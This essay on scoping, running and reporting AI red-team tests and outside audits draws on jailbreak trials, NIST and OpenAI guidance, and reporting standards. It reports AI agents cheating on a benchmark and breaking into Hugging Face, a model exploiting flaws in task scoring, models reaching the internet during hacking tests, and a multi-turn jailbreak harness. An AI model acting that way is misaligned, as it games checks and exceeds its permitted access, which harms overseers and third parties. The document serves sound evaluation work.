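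The team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs correct help with a long series of steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that each step is independent and that the attacker cannot rephrase a question and try again, so it probably makes partial jailbreaks look safer than they are. It also offers little reassurance if the attacker is an expert who lacks only one step.

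One report on the prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let testers see a little more text after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but a claim about the whole system would have to include it because an attacker can exploit a flaw in any component.

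Anthropic's later tests supply something like a positive control. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid testers sent 695,000 queries to a system of the earlier design and found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average. So such testers can find this kind of flaw when it exists. Testing of a much-improved system then found no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

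That is encouraging, but the second test was much smaller. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also counted less complete jailbreaks, which answered more than five of the eight questions. They found one, compared with an expected 3.7 at the old rate. If the new system were no better, a result that low would occur about 12 per cent of the time, and more often if the attempts were not independent.

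Testers in the bounty programme sent an intermediate version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. At the earlier rate, they would have found about three. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

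## How should a test be scoped so that it can support its claim?

Whether Anthropic's first trial found "nothing" depended on how complete an answer had to be and on whether a jailbreak that relied on a programming error counted. A sponsor who settles such questions after seeing the results can drift towards the flattering answer without meaning to. Scoping a test means settling them before the first attack, in roughly this order:

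1. State the decision that the test will inform and the claim it should support.
2. Write the threat model.
3. Fix the exact version of the system.
4. Set the rules of engagement.
5. List the constraints.
6. Choose the compensation.
7. Set the success criteria and the stopping rules.

A sponsor who hires the testers first and works out the claim later has to settle for whatever their methods happen to support.

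### Four guides and who wrote them

The oldest guide to these steps is NIST's 2008 manual on security testing, which predates modern AI. Its advice on rules of engagement mostly concerns authority, such as who may attack what and at what hours, and whom to call if something breaks.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators on testing AI models' abilities and safeguards. OpenAI has a stake in what counts as a fair test of its products, but some of its advice works against that interest. OpenAI asks evaluators to bring out the strongest performance a model can give, which makes a dangerous ability harder to miss.

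The other two guides cover only automated tests, in which a program gives a model set tasks and scores its replies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released one of them, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026. NIST concedes in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published the other, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. That guide explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

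These two guides agree on most points, but they are not independent. The network built on the NIST draft, and its members reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting that CAISI hosted in December 2025. According to NIST (2026), that consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts.

The sponsor of an AI red-team exercise therefore has to borrow from all four. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests.

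### The decision, the claim and the attacker

The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends starting with the decision the test will inform and naming the person who will make it. A company might be choosing between releasing a model, delaying it, and releasing it only to vetted customers. If no possible result would change that choice, the company doesn't need the test. The NIST draft starts similarly, by asking evaluators to write down how they will use the result as well as what they are measuring (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

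OpenAI sorts the claims into three kinds, and each needs a different set-up:

- **Capability**: the model can do a certain kind of task. Evaluators should give it the best tools and support that a capable user would have.
- **Safeguard performance**: the safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack. Evaluators should mount the strongest credible attack for the attacker in the threat model.
- **Comparison**: one system does better than another. Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.

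A test set-up that suits one kind of claim can be wrong for another. Using the same harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, tracks its progress and retries failed steps) for every model makes a comparison cleaner, but it can hide what one of the models is able to do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when its harness condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed available. Results also depend on the budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. In AISI's cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the upper limit.

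Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A refusal can look like inability when they are measuring capability, but it is a relevant result when they are measuring the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity tried its models both with and without safety measures. The International Network asks evaluators to record which setup they used and why.

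The network is stricter than OpenAI on one point. It wants evaluators to refine their prompts on one part of the data and report the score from a part they have not looked at, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total. OpenAI's playbook has no such rule, although red teams could benefit from one. A tester who keeps adjusting a jailbreak until it works on ten harmful requests doesn't know whether it will work on an eleventh. Testing it on a few held-back requests would help show whether it is universal.

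OpenAI's main advice for safeguard tests is to match the test to the adversary. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the same bypass pattern throughout a conversation. The attack worked across the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed prompts by hand might have missed it, and their failure to find a bypass would have supported a claim only about simpler attacks. OpenAI also warns that a test with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

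The threat model should therefore quantify the attacker's time and money. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where testers can measure it. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $2, a success costs $100 on average, which most criminals can afford despite the 2 per cent success rate.

### Three ways to test the same chatbot

The claim also determines whether red-teaming is the right method. NIST compared red-teaming with two alternatives in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), and published the results in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, abstract). Each was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning trips.

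In the television task, the fixed-prompt test consisted of three questions about the series *Friends*. The red team tried to make the chatbot reveal plot twists or withhold harmless information. Field testers asked about a series they wanted to know more about. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so applying the results to real secrets requires a further assumption. According to The AI Research Center's article, 51 red-teamers took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

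Specialists then read the conversations and judged, among other things, whether the chatbot had broken its rules. The table gives the scores from NIST (2025) on that question for three example applications. Higher scores mean more risk, and the maximum is 10.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
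| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because they did different tasks. Within each application, red-teaming gave a higher (worse) score than field testing, as one would expect when people are trying to cause failures. Results from the fixed prompts were less predictable, with the trip planner getting its best score and the meal planner its worst. This may be because the meal prompts combined awkward demands, such as hamburgers for a vegetarian and "the more raw, the better". The specialists annotated only 508 conversations in the whole pilot, so small gaps between scores may mean little.

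Each method suits a different decision. Red-teaming shows whether someone can make the chatbot fail, but not how often ordinary users will see it fail. NIST designed field testing to show whether, how often and for whom the technology does good or harm. Fixed prompts cover very little, but a developer can repeat them exactly after every change to the system. None of the three certifies a product, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for that purpose.

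### Fixing the system and the rules

The same model can have different instructions, filters, tools, memory and user permissions, and each of these can change the result, so the model's name alone does not identify the system under test. The International Network adds that a model's abilities can vary with the company that hosts it, and suggests comparing early results with published scores to detect a faulty copy. If the developer updates a filter partway through the test, the test covers two systems, and the testers need to know which system each attempt was made against.

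Any AI model that judges the results needs the same care. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, describes a test of how language models recommend homes. One of the test's main operational problems was the risk that a supplier would withdraw the judging model and break the whole procedure.

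The rules of engagement come next, and NIST's template for them has sections for the people involved, schedule, equipment, permitted and forbidden activities, and data handling. It also has an "exclude list" of systems that testers must not touch, which might include a payroll database too important to risk. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to consent in writing. Testers who want to depart from the rules need permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them.

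The exclude list records what the test will not cover. The template also has a section for assumptions and limitations, but includes nothing on how each limitation affects the conclusions. Van Riper assessed those effects for Millennium Challenge when he graded its constraints, but only once the exercise was nearly over. A sponsor can do this before the test, while there is still time to change the plan.

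### Twelve testers for 40 hours each

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI assistant to the public. It wants to claim that the assistant's safeguards will stop people who cannot program from getting working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attacker in its threat model is a beginner with an ordinary account, a few months to spare, and access to anything on the internet.

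The company hires 12 testers for 40 hours each. They work in English and use only the chat window. The company also promises not to suspend their accounts, and its lawyers forbid them to run any code they obtain. These last two conditions are also constraints, though they may not appear in summaries of the test.

| Constraint | What a real attacker could do instead | Effect on the result | Possible compensation | Claim to drop without it |
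|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 testers | Reuse a jailbreak that one of thousands of other people found | System looks safer | Testers with varied skills and a collection of published jailbreaks | That hardly any attackers would succeed |
| 40 hours each | Keep trying for months | System looks safer | A description of the safeguards and instant feedback on each attempt | That persistent attackers would fail |
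| English only | Use or mix other languages | System looks safer | Translations of the most promising attempts | Any claim about other languages |
| Chat window only | Use a program to make thousands of attempts | System looks safer | A program that types into the chat window | Any claim about automated attacks |
| No suspended accounts | Open new accounts, at some cost and risk | System looks less safe | A record of when monitoring would have suspended each tester | That attackers would succeed as easily as the testers |
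| No running of code | Run it and ask the assistant to fix the errors | Either way | A specialist who runs it on an isolated machine and passes on the errors | Any claim about whether the code works |

The compensation in the table is often partial. For example, translating an English jailbreak into Hindi shows whether it still works in Hindi, but doesn't show which jailbreaks a Hindi speaker would have invented. The company could instead hire some testers who speak other languages, which would remove part of the constraint.

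The ban on running code can lead testers to overcount or undercount successes. They may count a program as a success even though it would crash immediately, or abandon one that needed a single correction.

A test through the chat window provides little evidence about attacks through an API, a connection that lets other software use the assistant. This matters if the company also sells API access, because attackers can use that route. If the chat window is the only way in, real attackers have to use it too, but they can write a program to do the typing.

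The number of testers limits the claim even if nobody finds a flaw. Treating each tester as one independent campaign, the upper limit on the share of similar testers who would succeed within 40 hours is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22 per cent.

The best possible result is therefore compatible with about one tester in five breaking the safeguards. To bring the limit below 5 per cent, the company would need 59 testers without a success, or 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. Giving the same 12 people 80 hours would make each campaign more thorough, but the limit would still be 22 per cent.

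The company also has to decide whether the testers may share notes. Sharing makes them more likely to find a flaw, but their work no longer counts as 12 separate campaigns, so the calculation is no longer valid. One compromise is to keep them apart for 30 hours, record the results, and let them work together for the last 10.

If the company does nothing to compensate for the test's limits and no tester succeeds, it can claim that most people like these testers, working by hand in English through the chat window for about a week, would fail to get what the test counts as ransomware. If the testers are more skilled than the beginner in the threat model, the claim extends to beginners under the same conditions. This is still well short of the claim the company wanted to make. But the company knows this before paying for 480 hours of work, so it can add testers, allow automated attacks, or base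 its decision on something else.

A success would be less affected, because the first four constraints only limited what the testers could do. The company would still have to check whether its monitoring would have caught the tester first, and whether the code runs.

### Success criteria and stopping rules

"Working ransomware" needs a definition that two judges would apply in the same way. The company might require code that locks the files on a test machine after no more than three corrections by a specialist. Even careful definitions leave doubtful cases. In the ARIA pilot, NIST had specified what each chatbot could and could not reveal, yet in 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements the specialists could not tell whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Trying the definition on sample replies before the test would expose much of this vagueness.

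The criteria should also cover harmless requests. ARIA counted it as a violation when a chatbot withheld information it was allowed to give, so a chatbot could not pass by refusing everything. Without a similar rule, the company's assistant could pass by refusing to write any code.

Evaluators should decide in advance which apparent successes to disqualify, because the choice can change the result a great deal. OpenAI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. People may also have to check the automatic scoring. In the housing test, NFHA found invented answers and faulty prompts only when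 staff read the raw data.

The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments and draft the results report before they receive the model. A red team adapts its attacks as it goes, so it cannot list them in advance, but it can still write down beforehand what counts as a success, how many attempts each tester gets, and what the company will do after each possible outcome.

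NIST's template calls for safety rules on when to halt a test and how to resume it, because testers may damage something or come across a real intruder. The rules should also cover whether testers may continue after a serious finding. If they have to stop at the first jailbreak, the company will learn that one exists but not how many others there are. A halt reduces the testing time behind any clean result, so the sponsor should make up the lost hours or subtract them from the reported total.

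Other stopping rules prevent a sponsor from testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a flawed system has a 50 per cent chance of passing any one test. If the developer may take the test three times, making only cosmetic repairs in between, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The plan should set the number of rounds and count all of them. A real repair creates a new version, which needs a new test that includes some attacks the repair was not designed to stop.

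### Do detailed rules make testers predictable?

Rules like these may seem to defeat the purpose of a red team, which is to do what nobody expected. The 2008 NIST guide gives this worry some basis. It calls for significant detail about what will happen on the target network, so that all parties know what to expect, and for the network addresses of the testers' machines. Administrators may set their alarms to ignore those addresses if this suits the goals of the test. Doing so in a test of whether defenders would notice an intruder would be as damaging as showing the guards the simulations the day before.

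According to the AI Research Center's article, the rules should fix the target, the testers' authority, the evidence they must keep and the conditions for stopping, and leave the methods open within those limits. Requiring testers to log every prompt and reply does not restrict which attacks they can try, but requiring them to use a given list of 500 prompts reduces the test to a static attack set. NIST suggests using software to record testers' keystrokes, which documents what they did without making them announce it beforehand.

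A rule about authority can also limit which attacks are tested. A ban on touching customers' data, for example, rules out every attack that needs the data. The sponsor may have good reasons for the ban, but should list it among the test's constraints and state its effect on the result. Detailed rules also need not warn the defenders, who usually don't have to see them, as in the European bank tests.

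In the ransomware example, the company can tell its 12 testers which accounts to use, what to record and when to stop, but let them work out how to persuade the assistant. If a tester has a promising idea that the rules forbid, someone who can change the rules should be available to decide quickly. If that person says no, the company has another constraint to list, and this time it knows a specific attack that the test left untried.

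## How should the result be reported, and who should judge it?

Suppose the company in the ransomware example runs its test as planned and none of the 12 testers succeeds. If it then announces that it red-teamed the assistant and found it safe, its customers cannot tell whether a dozen people tried for a week or a thousand tried for a year. To weigh the result, they need to know:

- which version of the system the testers attacked, and with which safeguards on
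- who the testers were, how skilled they were and who paid them
- how much time, access and help they had
- which methods the rules forbade, and what the defenders knew in advance
- how many trials there were, how many succeeded, and what counted as a success
- where the test departed from the plan
- what nobody tested.

The number of successes is hard to interpret without the number of trials, since two jailbreaks from 12 testers are more worrying than two from 12,000. Departing from the plan can also change the claim that the result supports, for example if each tester loses ten of the 40 planned hours to an outage.

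### What developers have disclosed

Public reports on AI red-teaming have rarely contained all this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Organisers shared specific examples of harmful output from only three of the exercises, and published the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, from only one of those. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers, but not what their expert teams cost.

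These gaps matter because the exercises differed so much. Two involved six or seven months of testing before release, while crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers short of time kept attacking the same weakness because it quickly produced harmful replies, so risks that were harder to expose may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues want reports to name any significant risk that the team knowingly left out of its testing.

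All six exercises found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Developers instead proposed fixes, often described too vaguely for outsiders to judge whether they were sufficient. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". They do not dismiss the method, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

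Reporting was still poor in 2026. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one measured outcome reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine gave the correlation between trials, which readers need to interpret the counts. A reader who sees "no harmful replies" without the number of trials cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

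Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that disclosure is worst for the safety claims with the highest stakes. A developer may announce, for example, that an outside red team found that a model gave no help with weapons of mass destruction above a certain threshold. Developers almost never publish the protocol behind such a claim or the reason for the threshold. Key parts of the risk report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview remained redacted, even though the model had a public technical report and independent evaluations.

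### Three standards for reports

The most detailed standard is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat, the test's design and grading, the model version and its active safeguards, the model's scores, a comparison with human scores, and the developer's interpretation.

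Several criteria make it harder to choose a flattering interpretation after seeing the results. Developers have to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. For example, a developer might register in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would only mean that the developer has to test further. Developers also have to report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

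Reviewers award a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, and count only information in the report itself. The score rates the report rather than the model. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws. They also warn that this first version of the standard is not sufficient for red-teaming.

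Kaur's template is narrower and more mathematical. It has 22 fields, which a laboratory fills in once for each model and category of harm before using a null result as evidence of safety. The laboratory states whether it is counting prompts or whole campaigns, then gives exact counts, an upper limit on the failure rate, and how often the same procedure finds flaws in unsafe and acceptable systems. It also enters the strongest claim these numbers allow. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out, the laboratory must say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

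Kaur argues that laboratories already hold all the data they need. That seems optimistic for the detection rates, which are hard to estimate, but a laboratory could publish the counts and the upper limit with almost no effort.

Canada's AI Safety Institute offers broader guidance, covering every kind of evaluation, in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada). At minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. Almost all results should have a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 per cent is not necessarily better. The guidance has no scoring system, and an evaluator could meet it with vague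 disclosures.

| What a reader wants to know | STREAM | Kaur's template | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system | Exact version and active safeguards | The model | Version and settings |
| How many trials and failures | Number of test items and runs, scores, uncertainty | Exact counts and the unit counted | Confidence intervals |
| Whether the test would have found a flaw | How testers drew out the model's abilities | Detection rates for unsafe and acceptable systems | Why the method suits the purpose |
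| What conclusion follows | The conclusion and what would refute it | The strongest claim the numbers allow | The uses to which the result applies |
| Conflicts of interest | No item | No item | Required |
| Forbidden methods and departures from the plan | No item | No item | No item |

The last row is the most serious gap for a constrained adversarial test, but older sources can partly fill it. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red teams covers the methods they may use, whether they have a time limit, and whether their resources match those of a real adversary. The European bank tests already require red teams to list every leg-up and every departure from the plan. A sponsor could create a usable red-team report form by combining these items with Kaur's counts and the Canadian disclosure of conflicts.

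### Keeping the attacks secret

A report that lets other researchers repeat a successful attack also lets criminals repeat it. Published test prompts can also end up in the training data of later models.

The Canadian guidance proposes different levels of detail for three audiences. In the ransomware example, the public would learn who the testers were, what limits they worked under and how many succeeded. A government institute could see the attempts under suitable controls, and the developer would receive everything it needs to fix the flaws. Under STREAM, a developer may leave sensitive details out of its report if an independent body sees them and adds a statement about them. Readers then have to trust that the body is competent and independent, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

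Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that a claim's strength depend on who has seen the evidence. A claim has full support if the evidence is public, and strong but qualified support if only confidential reviewers have seen it. If no outsider may see it, the developer can mention the result as background but cannot use it to justify a release. This would give developers a reason to share evidence with reviewers. However, the proposal concerns papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI research conference, and would not bind a company that publishes safety claims on its own website.

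Most of the facts a reader would want, such as that 12 people worked for 40 hours each, are of little use to an attacker. Naming the untested areas is riskier because it suggests where to look for weaknesses. A company can limit that risk by naming broad areas, such as attacks in languages other than English, and giving the details only to trusted reviewers. An attacker could guess the broad areas anyway, and a customer who doesn't know about them may assume the test covered everything.

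### Rewording three overclaims

The table rewrites three claims so that the evidence supports them. The first comes from the ransomware example, with an invented version number. The second is what Joint Forces Command said about Millennium Challenge 2002. The third applies a typical phrase to a real evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

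| Overclaim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| "We red-teamed the assistant and found it safe." | "Twelve testers spent 40 hours each trying to get ransomware from version 2.1, by hand, in English and through the chat window. None obtained code that met our definition. At 95 per cent confidence, at most 22 per cent of similar testers would succeed under these conditions. We did not test automated attacks, other languages or longer efforts, and testers could not run the code." |
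| "The exercise validated all the major concepts." | "Specialists from the standing headquarters helped a replacement staff organise itself within days. The new intelligence process failed to warn of the attack on the fleet. From 29 July we controlled the red forces, so our victory is not evidence that the concepts would defeat a determined enemy." |
| "Independent experts tested the model for biological risks." | "SecureBio ran its biology and biosecurity evaluations on two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026." |

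The first rewrite will disappoint the marketing department, because 22 per cent sounds alarming beside "none". But without the figure, readers might assume that the true rate is close to zero. The third rewrite is accurate but incomplete. Readers learn that the work took eight days and may not have covered the version released to the public, but they still need the scores, the safeguards that were active, and any differences between the tested and released versions.

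### Who sets the limits and announces the verdict

A sponsor that controls both the test and the announcement, as Joint Forces Command did in Millennium Challenge, has little reason to publish such sentences. AI developers often have similar control over tests of their models. Feffer and colleagues note that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest. An external team may recommend it but usually cannot enforce it.

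Developers also decide how long outsiders have to test a system. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, according to miclchen, and had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for one developer, none of whom had continuous access for more than three weeks before release.

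*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an outside assessment could have found. Red-teaming is one part of these audits, which also examine how the company makes decisions and protects its systems.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to versions of one system, some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
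| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some of the models' internals, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

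The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. The proposal estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which auditors with three weeks of API access found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is much better than calling the system "safe", because it specifies the time, the access and the ability tested. It would be better still if it also included the number of attempts and some evidence that the auditors could have found the ability if it existed.

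The levels also address the mistake of judging a whole company by one model, which even a perfect test of that model would not prevent. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot and a less restricted model that only its staff use, so an accurate audit of the chatbot can still mislead readers about the company. The chatbot may also change a week after the audit, when someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

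To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain business from such a system.

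### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Leading developers have now promised outside audits, but largely on their own terms. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

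On 3 December the White House announced deadlines after meeting representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for checking those controls are in place.

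The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could therefore keep its promise by allowing either a three-week check of one model or years of access to everything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, but Desai heads a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body that would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

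OpenAI's first agreements show how much the terms can vary. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

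- **Apollo Research** will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

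ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessor needs. Apollo, METR and Transluce can use that access to judge OpenAI's safety work. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, because its main audience is the company it studies.

### The case for limiting access and the case against

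Developers have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls restrict some information, and that an auditor who works for several competitors could pass secrets between them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems far better.

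Outside tests can also cause harm. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking abilities, including some by the UK AI Security Institute. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which a thorough test of abilities requires.

Critics object to how much control the companies keep. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and the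 choice of assessors, but says the agreements give less access than Altman had promised.

Money and personal ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial links in an open letter. Charities can fund evaluators instead, but personal ties may remain. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw.

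Staff may also hesitate to speak to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if employees fear being fired for speaking candidly.

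The developers' reasons justify secure rooms, company-issued devices, confidentiality agreements and careful isolation of the models. They do less to justify letting the company choose which employees an evaluator meets, since a confidentiality agreement can cover any employee. Deep access is also possible in practice. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors, so the institute could look for universal jailbreaks.

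Where a company imposes limits, the evaluator needs the right to publish them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated, with six days on site. They disclosed in their report that there was too much material to read, and that they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones rightly cites this as a weakness, but readers can allow for it because the investigators were free to report it.
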